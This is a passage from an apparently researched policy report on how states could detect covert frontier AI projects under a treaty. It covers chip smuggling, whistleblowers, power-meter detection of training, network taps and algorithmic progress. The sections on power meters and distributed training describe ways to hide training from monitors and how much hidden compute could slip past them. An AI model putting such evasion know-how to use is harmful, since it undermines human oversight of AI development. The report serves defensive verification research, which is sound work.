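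Public allegations of smuggling, most of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 also depends on a guess about what share of smuggling becomes public. Its middle guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which might not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

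Epoch AI makes a second estimate from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers, and Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar but add little independent support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

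Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro prices, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But not all servers contain AI chips, and the method works only while China publishes the figures.

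More recent estimates are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, or the equivalent of more if many of the chips are newer. Grunewald thinks that smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

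A government trying to stop a covert project also needs to learn about the chips in time. Prosecutors often reconstruct shipments long after they happened, because catching a smuggler once exposes the earlier deals. This makes the record of chip shipments more complete but may give no warning time. But officials learn of cases before the public does. The US Commerce Department, for example, had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

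A covert frontier project could be easier or harder to catch than these smugglers. They served many buyers and advertised for customers, which is how journalists found them. A government buying for itself wouldn't need to advertise, but it would need a huge number of chips, and large orders attract attention. When one broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, apparently out of concern for the expensive equipment. Epoch AI counts those chips as smuggled despite the inspection.

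### Chips made in China

China also makes its own AI chips, in factories that foreigners can't audit. The main designer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. The controls limited Huawei's output, but they also moved its production away from the companies that outsiders can most easily watch.

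Outsiders have little evidence of how many chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI lists exactly 100,000 of one Ascend model and 12,500 of another for each of the first three quarters of 2024. Nvidia's quarterly sales can be estimated from its revenue, but Epoch AI has no equivalent data for Huawei, and it warns readers not to take the confidence intervals too literally. Its figures for those nine months come to about 135,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei actually made twice as many, the extra chips would be enough for a project larger than the one in the worked example.

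The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because there is too little information. But some Chinese sites are visible. Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2's.

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power vary with the method. Epoch AI's ownership data gives just over 5% excluding smuggled chips, or about 9% with its middle estimate of smuggling added. Epoch's newer import data, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, puts China at about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022. The last two figures cover different periods but are close, so China probably doesn't have several times as much computing power as outsiders think. But the estimates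 differ by enough that 1% of the world total could easily go undiscovered.

China's chip industry remains small by comparison. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they expect export controls to keep it from catching up by 2030. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make, probably also limits how many chips Huawei can finish. But Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, so the part of China's supply that foreigners know least about has become more important.

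### People who know

A large AI project also needs researchers, technicians, builders, suppliers and officials who pay for it. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to learn from these people: protected channels for whistleblowers, inspectors' interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They think each could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully, and that whistleblower programs could start without new technology. But they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

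Neither Baker and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the chance that human sources would expose a covert project. A simple model shows how much that chance could depend on the number of people who know the secret. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who know | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
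|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

Nobody knows the right value of *p*. A government would lower it by choosing loyal people and threatening them with prison, while a good program for protecting whistleblowers abroad might raise it. Fewer people could expose the project than work on it, since an electrician at a secret site may think it is an ordinary data center. The model still suggests that a project of 100 people could stay secret for years even if one of 5,000 could not. If AI does more of the research, a project will need fewer people.

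Suppliers may know less about a project's purpose but more about its size. A company that sells hundreds of transformers or chillers knows roughly how much equipment it has delivered and where. The smaller the project, the harder its orders are to distinguish from those of other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect human traces in general to be harder to detect at small facilities, because these employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

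Another possible sign of a covert project is researchers disappearing from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The sign would be weaker for AI because the leading AI companies already keep much of their best work private, and a covert project inside one of them could use researchers who had never published much or who kept their old job titles. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, while five include protections for whistleblowers.

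Spying depends less directly on a project's size. Bigger projects have more people to recruit and produce more messages to intercept, but one well-placed source could expose even a very small project. The difficulty is knowing whom to target, and small projects leave fewer clues.

The agencies keep secret how good they are at this. Baker and colleagues list open research problems for the technical methods but none for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence, partly because their own work was unclassified. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest hidden data center agencies could find is hard to estimate from public information. This uncertainty probably discourages some covert projects, since a government considering one can't tell whether its rivals would notice. The secrecy is less useful to a treaty's smaller members, who would have to trust a great power's claim to have found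 a violation, perhaps without seeing the evidence.

### The surprise at DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and cost far less to use. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry.

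DeepSeek had been openly publishing models and technical papers for more than a year, and had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, and reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The training took less than two months. Scher and colleagues put R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit in their draft treaty. A cluster of 2,048 H800s draws about 3 MW, which is too small for satellites to identify reliably.

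People disagree about whether this was an intelligence failure. Those who say it was point out that Washington had restricted chip exports largely to slow Chinese AI, so it had good reason to follow China's best developers closely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month that his company had taken notice of V3 when it came out, and that the model was roughly what one should have expected from the steady fall in training costs. If he was right, specialists had the relevant information, and the surprise was mostly among investors and politicians. What American intelligence agencies had told the government isn't public. They may have missed DeepSeek's progress, or reported it to officials who didn't pay attention.

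Either way, the case is weak evidence on whether agencies can find a secret data center, since nobody had to find DeepSeek. It is more worrying for sabotage deterrence, which requires governments to judge how far a rival has got. Even the size of DeepSeek's chip stock remained in dispute. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 25 times as many as it reported using to train V3. Both figures could be true, because a company can have many more chips than it uses for one training run.

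## Can outsiders tell what a known data center is doing and how far its AI has advanced?

A government that has found a rival's data center and estimated how many chips it holds still doesn't know whether the rival is using them to answer customers' questions or to train the world's most capable model.

### Training a model and running one

*Inference* is running a finished model to produce text, code or images, as happens every time a chatbot answers. Unlike training, it uses the model's numbers without changing them.

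*Beyond Training* (2026) describes today's compute governance as governance of training, because rules such as the EU's AI Act count only the operations used to train a model. This focus suits a treaty because governments can stop new models while people go on using the old ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on telling training apart from use, since its inspectors have to check that the chips it leaves running aren't doing large-scale training.

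Stopping training no longer stops all progress. Developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, and *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes about as much computing as a small training run. Training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

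Automated AI research makes the distinction between training and inference even less reliable. The leading companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, and an AI that designs a better training method is doing inference. Thousands of copies could do this in a data center that never trains anything, and from outside it would look like a busy chatbot service. An inspector could correctly report that the site was doing only inference and still miss the most important research in the country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests monitoring what the models are working on, which is far more intrusive than measuring power. It adds that people may object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

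### What a host could allow

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies, security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The table adds inspectors with cameras. It also lists the re-running of declared work separately, whereas Baker and colleagues combine it with the sensors.

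| Method | What it can show | What the host must allow | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips stay in place, or stay switched off | People and cameras inside the building | Usable now |
| Re-running declared work | A declared job really produced its stated result | Use of the code, model and data, at least inside a sealed computer | Pilot systems |
| Network taps | Declared work accounts for the data going in and out | Devices on the cables | Pilot systems |
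| Power sensors | Chips have the rhythm of training | A meter on the power supply | Simulations and single-chip tests |
| On-chip features | Which program a chip ran | Secure chips, possibly new ones | Years of development |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Potentially any violation | Protection for informants and access to staff; nothing for intelligence | Usable now, with unknown effectiveness |

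Inspectors could start work as soon as a host let them in. Scher and Thiergart want them to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. An inspector can't tell by looking at a running server whether it is training a model, but she can confirm that a server is off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback if other checks leave doubt. The operator would cut the power, and inspectors would make sure it stayed off.

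Inspectors can learn what running chips are doing by having the operator declare every job and then repeating a random sample. If 1% of the declarations are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many jobs the data center ran. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work over 100 days is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even the strict limit in the draft treaty. Sampling therefore requires relatively few checks, assuming that the jobs are of similar size and that a check always exposes a false declaration.

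Re-running a job proves only that the job happened. Inspectors also have to rule out undeclared work, and network taps are one way to do this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the connection between the data center and the outside world. It records the time and a *hash* of all traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also relies on random samples from records that the operator can't change afterwards, and adds physical monitoring and periodic wiping of the machines' memory.

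The operator could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training one model exchange huge updates, while chips serving customers send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. If the outside connection carried 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update to a model of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, would take more than a day. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

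Security features in the chips could eventually give the most detailed picture of what a data center is doing. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant version exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work started today, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could, in less than two years, design and test a separate secure processor that could be added to existing chips.

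Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Some, though, are moving past the design stage. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported for TIME in August on a small group of engineers developing this technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two of the efforts. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

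In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools. According to Fortune (2026), the labs want a neutral way to verify that everyone is slowing down, because a company that slows down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. But tools that work on a rack may not work on a campus of 100,000 chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down until better tools allowed them to turn back on.

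### Detecting training with a power meter

Power meters are attractive because inspectors can install them outside the operator's control, often without touching the chips. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often such a meter would misclassify other work as training. Two studies have since provided some numbers.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from its regular cycle of power use. During training, the chips all calculate, then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by roughly 30% during each exchange. Inference has no such regular cycle because customers' requests arrive irregularly. In a real training run, the cycle's frequency drifts as slow or overheated chips delay the others, so the paper uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research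 that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

In simulated data centers whose operators did not try to hide training, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data. The false alarm rate was 1% per five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a data center doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day.

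A second test combines evidence from many windows. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. If inspectors restarted it every morning at 1,000 data centers, they would have to investigate one or two false alarms a day, which seems manageable.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight strategies for hiding the training, at various strengths. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The most successful strategy hid the training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test detected 87% of those runs within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence wasn't building up, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

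Hiding also required more computing. In an experiment with a very small language model, this strategy needed 93% more to train the model equally well, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another needed 267% more, and within six hours the test detected every run that used it. On the same chips, 93% more computing would turn a 100-day run into a 193-day run, giving a whistleblower or a spy more time to expose it.

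If these results hold up in real buildings, a meter could detect that a state has secretly converted a known data center to training on the first day of a 100-day run. That would close one of the worst gaps in warning time. However, the simulated training runs used 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, so the results reveal little about whether a meter could detect a run that uses a small part of a large site. A few hundred chips would be enough to break the strictest proposed limit.

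Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, which is the main weakness of their work. They based their model of training on published data, but they had to build their own model of inference and haven't checked it against real power records. Some innocent work, such as processing large batches of documents, has a rhythm similar to training, and a treaty might permit small training runs that the meter would also pick up.

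*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested detection on real hardware, though on only one chip. A probe clamped to the power supply of an H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier software that learned to recognize training directly was about 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguised training.

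One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but the rate it implies would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. Inspectors could instead put probes on 100 chips chosen at random. If 3% of the site's chips were doing hidden training, and the operator couldn't keep that work off the probed chips, there would be a 95% chance that at least one probed chip was involved. Inspectors would still get about 11 false alarms an hour at that rate.

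The method also depends on recordings that cover all the permitted work and nothing else. If they leave some of it out, the software usually raises so many false alarms that the mistake is obvious. But if they include some training, the software can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson found that running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures but not all.

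### Why power can't measure total computing

Enforcing a treaty's FLOP limit also requires knowing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden work a chip could do without its energy use looking suspicious. They assume a perfect meter and an inspector who knows that the declared work really ran.

The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation isn't fixed. On Nvidia's A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the declared type of work. An inspector has to accept any total up to the higher figure. If the work really cost the lower figure, 1.09 picojoules per declared operation are left over, and a hidden operation can cost as little as 0.51. The chip's idle power also varies, and this adds room for hidden work equal to another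 0.26 of the chip's capacity. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The chip is free 58% of the time and can do some kinds of arithmetic twice as fast as the declared kind. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do if it spent all its time on the declared kind.

The 116% figure is an upper bound that assumes every condition favors the cheater at once, and perhaps no real program could reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 41% of capacity on a real A100 without exceeding the energy limit. The maximum for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%, and at either end of that range the energy limit is useless for enforcing a cap.

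If inspectors could re-run the declared work on similar chips, the bound would fall to 34%. It would fall to 5.9% if one also assumes that the hidden work resembles the real AI calculations Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip is never cold. But both figures require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to check. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 100%.

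Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and offer no formula for a whole data center. If their most favorable figure, 5.9%, also held for 100,000 H100s, that share of the chips' peak capacity over 100 days would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the training compute of GPT-4 and 100 times the draft treaty's limit. Power meters look promising for flagging large training runs, but inspectors enforcing a low limit will also need network taps, re-running or secure chips.

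### Progress that outsiders can't measure

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Computing power is a less reliable guide to what an AI can do, because better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same chips. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result helps a developer as much as a second data center would, but it requires no construction that outsiders could photograph.

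Finding such methods can take very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP, which is roughly two days of computing on eight H100s. Even the very strict draft treaty would leave 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, enough to have developed that half.

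However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale. Researchers who want to be sure of an idea eventually need a lot of chips, which makes them easier to notice. But if they own a large data center for other reasons, the test may look like any other job, and an inspector would have to read the code to know that it involved a new idea.

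Outsiders also see models late, because companies test and use new models internally before releasing them and may never release some. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but it released the model in March 2023. For those seven months, a foreign government that judged OpenAI by its public products would have been judging an older model. A company whose AI speeds up its own research has another reason to keep its best model to itself. A government relying on sabotage deterrence would be trying to estimate how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, and the confusion over DeepSeek shows how hard it can be to judge a company's progress even when it publishes its work.

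With the owner's cooperation, inspectors could test the models directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests testing them repeatedly and looking for improvements that the declared work doesn't explain. The inspectors could confirm that the model they were testing was the one in use by comparing hashes of the two models' weights.

The same work proposes placing full-time auditors inside AI companies and using AI tools to scan the companies' code for banned research. The auditors would resemble the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and an auditor who represents a rival would be much less welcome.

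### Inspectors who might steal secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. But states may also refuse an agreement because of the verification it requires, since an inspector who reads training code to check for anything forbidden can remember valuable techniques. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

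The methods that prove the most tend to require the most access. A meter on a building's power supply reveals little about the model inside. Re-running a job requires the code, the data and often the model itself. Even sensors can leak secrets if they are precise enough. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic fields around the chips. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second from one chip, while a building meter takes two a second, so a host might reasonably worry more about the probe.

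Ideas are harder to protect than models. Suppose inspectors re-run jobs on a sealed computer, and at most 1,000 bits a second can leak out. At that rate, stealing a model of a trillion numbers at one byte each would take about 250 years, but a 5,000-character description of a new training method would get out in 40 seconds.

Engineers have proposed several ways to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it. Amodo wants the two sides to agree on a short list of claims, such as "these chips are doing only inference", and to withhold the model, the customers' data and everything else. Chips with *confidential computing* can keep data encrypted while proving which program is running. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending this to a whole data center, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can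 check. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. MIRI treats it only as a possible alternative because it still takes too much computing for large AI models.

Both sides then have to trust the equipment that does the checking. A Chinese operator might suspect an American-designed chip of leaking secrets, and an American inspector might suspect a computer that had been in Chinese hands. Scher and Thiergart say a data center that both sides trust would be hard to achieve. MIRI's design would repeat the calculation on several different trusted computers, so that one compromised machine couldn't determine the result. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a similar system, tries to avoid the problem altogether, but it doesn't cover data centers that the inspectors don't know about.

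Encryption can hide a model from inspectors, but they still learn which building it is in and how large the project is. A state that fears sabotage has reason to object, because a rival could use this information to choose targets. The rival may already know the location from satellite images, but an inspection could confirm which of several similar buildings matters most. That could also keep the rival from attacking the wrong one. Some proposals include remote switches for turning off chips, and the inspected state would have to worry about who could use them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

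## Will dangerous AI projects stay large enough to detect?

Nearly every detection method works better on large projects than on small ones, so how long these methods stay useful depends on how quickly a dangerous project could shrink. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs for a given result. Newer chips fit more computing power into each building, and new training methods let developers split one training run among distant sites.

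### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The name is a little misleading because the measure also includes gains from better training data, which may account for most of the progress, according to Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The standard estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues derived it in 2024 from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools it with similar estimates for image recognition and for the hardware-adjusted price of running open models. The estimates range from about 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

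Studies of newer models find faster progress, but with very wide ranges. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, but the result varies from no progress to 50-fold depending on the family of models used. A second method in the same paper gives ninefold. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

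The highest estimate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author. Scher took a range of scores on a composite of ten benchmarks and tracked how the size of the smallest training run to reach each score fell over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The trend lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two or three models.

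A critic in the comments objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 had used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look too efficient by comparison. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic still called the method unreliable but forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year on the same measure. Scher expected a 20-fold fall, so they disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

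The threefold and 20-fold rates differ partly because Scher measured how little compute a developer needs to match a model that already exists. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the stronger model first, so the faster rates fit a state copying a rival's AI better than a state trying to build something nobody has built, as it would have to under a successful halt treaty.

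Another recent Epoch AI figure, a 13-fold yearly fall, measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, not training compute (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). It therefore can't be used to estimate how fast a hidden training site could shrink. That cost also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their prices. It can even fall because training runs get bigger, since a developer can train a small model for longer to make it cheap to run. By one estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

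### More computing in each building

The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year according to Scher and Thiergart, or 1.37-fold according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). This makes a project cheaper, but its visibility to satellites and in power records depends on how many megawatts it uses. Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha site implies that computing power per megawatt there will grow about 1.65-fold a year until 2028. This rate is only a rough guide because it comes from one site with one company's chips.

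Recent sales also support this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled.

Better chips let a project fit the same number of H100-equivalents into a smaller building with a smaller cooling plant. A covert project would benefit only if it could get those chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the project would have to use old ones.

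### How soon a project could drop out of sight

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100 days to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year and the training time stays the same, the number of H100-equivalents needed after *t* years is:

100,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ

It reaches 10,000, near the size at which satellite detection weakens, when *r*ᵗ = 10, or *t* = 1 ÷ log₁₀ *r*. At the standard threefold rate, this takes about 2.1 years. The table shows how the date changes with the rate. The last column gives the time until a 100 MW project needs only 10 MW, counting both better algorithms and the 1.65-fold yearly gain in computing per megawatt.

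| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the rate | Years to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Date, counting from December 2026 | Years to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 | April 2030 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold | Standard estimate | 2.1 | January 2029 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | March 2028 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 | December 2027 | 0.8 |
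| 20-fold | Scher's expectation for catching up | 0.8 | September 2027 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 0.6 | July 2027 | 0.5 |

Raising the rate from threefold to tenfold brings the date forward by only 13 months, and even the slowest rate in the table leaves less than three and a half years.

The assumed starting size matters as much. If the dangerous capability would take a million H100-equivalents today, shrinking the project to 10,000 would take another 2.1 years at the threefold rate. The limit of detection is also uncertain. If intelligence agencies could find sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, they could detect the project for another 2.1 years. But someone with only commercial images and no tip can realistically find only sites above about 50 to 100 MW, and might already have trouble finding the 100,000-chip project.

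The formula also assumes steady progress. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps, which would give inspectors little time to adjust. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would immediately cut the needs of the project in the example from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 14,000.

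### Training across distant sites

Rahman finds that developers can increasingly spread a large training run over many distant sites, which weakens any rule that relies on spotting large clusters. The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments, so it is least certain for the largest runs. Unlike improvements in algorithms and chips, this trend has no established yearly rate.

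Spreading a run out also makes it less efficient than using one big cluster, so the project needs more chips and more people to install and maintain them. The countermeasures that Rahman recommends mostly exploit these extra needs. The ratings in the table are Rahman's judgments, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Effect against non-state groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
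|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Owners would have to tell the registry whenever they acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip. Authorities could also check roughly where chips are by having them reply to coded messages from servers at known locations. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 km from the server. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong. But today's chips lack this feature, and engineers can't add it to many of them, so authorities won't be able to locate those chips this way for as long as they remain useful.

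Whistleblower programs need no new hardware. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar program for illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants one for unauthorized training. The rating against states is low because insiders in another country's secret program are hard to reach.

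Existing proposals use processing speed alone to decide which clusters owners must register. Rahman's memory limit would close this gap by also requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. In the simulation, the limit forces an evader to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. This raises the cost of a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by only about 50%, but each extra site increases the chance that someone will notice.

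Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's nuclear facilities, though the pandemic stopped them in March 2020 and they never resumed. Challenge inspections suit distributed training because evidence from one site can expose the others. Rahman suggests adding financial investigations, since large secret purchases of chips leave a trail, as money laundering does.

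None of these measures rates "high" against a state, and states are the main worry for the proposals discussed here. Rahman thinks the measures together would make distributed projects detectable again. If so, detection would depend much more on chip records and informants than on satellites.

### Why dangerous projects might stay large

The years-to-10,000 calculation holds capability fixed, but the best AI keeps improving. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Algorithms also improve threefold a year, and together these gains are equivalent to 13.5 times as much compute each year. A hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore be about 11 months behind. If it stayed the same size for a year while the leader grew, its lag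 would grow to nearly a year and a half.

This should reassure a government that mainly fears being overtaken. It is much less reassuring under a halt treaty, because the leaders have stopped and the hidden project can catch up. A model that is dangerous in itself also remains just as dangerous when someone else has a better one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) has evidence both that dangerous projects will stay large and that they could shrink. Progress at the frontier came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5. This suggests that building the best AI will still require an enormous data center. But the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, which supports the worry about shrinking projects. The study also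 found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. A covert team without the best methods might therefore have to build a much larger site, though a team inside a leading company wouldn't have this problem.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions whether small projects benefit much from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations and added estimates from other studies, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger, chiefly the switch to transformers.

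This supports the opposing case less than it appears to. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about 6 × 10²⁵ in 100 days, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. A hidden cluster of that size is small only compared with today's frontier, and it would get most of the benefits of scale. The more relevant implication is that algorithmic progress may slow if training runs stop growing, as they would under a treaty.

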